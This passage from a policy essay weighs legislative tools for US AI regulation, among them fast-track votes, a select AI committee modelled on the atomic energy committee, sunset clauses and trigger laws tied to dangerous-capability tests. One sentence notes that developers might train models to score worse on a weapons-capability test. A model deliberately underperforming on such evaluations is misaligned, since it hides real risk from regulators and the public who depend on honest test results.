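A narrower exception looks more useful. Since the 1970s Congress has sometimes promised trade agreements a vote by a deadline, with no amendments and no filibuster. An AI law could promise the same for an agency's proposals to update technical thresholds. This would mainly help with revising the law, which is where fast-changing technology causes the most trouble. Passing the law would still take the usual 60 Senate votes, though, and either chamber could later change its procedures.

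**A select committee on AI**, which Khan and colleagues recommend, would deal with the overlapping claims of existing committees. Each chamber can create one by resolution, and the new House majority could do so in January. A committee that can only hold hearings would change little. The House had a bipartisan AI task force in 2024, and it produced a long report but did not lead to a frontier AI law.

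Congress went much further from 1946 to 1977, when a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, handled the nuclear bills of both. It could move quickly and its members learned the subject, but critics came to see it as too close to the industry it oversaw. An AI committee with similar powers would let lobbyists concentrate on one committee, and existing committee chairs would resist losing jurisdiction. It also would not have gotten the 2026 bills a floor vote.

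**Sunset clauses**, which make a law expire on a set date, could win over legislators who fear being stuck with a bad rule. Khan and colleagues favor them as a way to act before everyone agrees. A sponsor can add one to a bill without any separate reform. The clause also changes who benefits from deadlock, because the law expires if Congress does nothing.

A law with an expiry date can lapse even when it has broad support. A federal program that set security rules for chemical plants at risk of terrorist attack lapsed in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator objected to a quick vote and the Senate left for its summer break. An AI testing law could lapse the same way, and companies would only need to delay its renewal. It would be safer to make the duty to test permanent and let only the technical thresholds expire, with an agency able to replace them. Congress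 could also require a review by a fixed date without ending the law.

**Trigger laws** take effect when a stated condition occurs. Congress could pass a licensing system now and have it start once government testers find that a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, or once an AI incident causes a set amount of damage. Khan and colleagues propose frameworks of this kind. With such a law in place, Congress wouldn't need to agree today on how close the danger is, or write a law in the middle of a crisis. Amodei thinks the most powerful systems may eventually require stricter rules than the testing he now supports, but he doesn't want to impose those rules yet. A trigger would let Congress write some of them in advance.

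The hard part of writing a law that takes effect automatically is choosing the trigger. Since 1970, a federal law has started extra unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment rate passes a certain level, and the government already publishes that rate. Nobody publishes an equally settled measure of whether a model can help build a weapon. If the trigger were a test, developers might train models to do worse on it, and METR's experience suggests that a good test can become too easy within months. An incident is easier to confirm, but a law triggered by one would take effect only after the first disaster.

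Someone also has to declare that the condition has occurred. Since 1892 the Supreme Court has let Congress make a law depend on a factual finding by the president. But a president who calls the danger a hoax could decline to make the finding or remove the official who was about to make it. Congress could let an outside panel's finding start a deadline for the agency and allow states to sue if the agency missed it. Such a bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, but a senator who expects the condition never to occur would have less reason to vote no.
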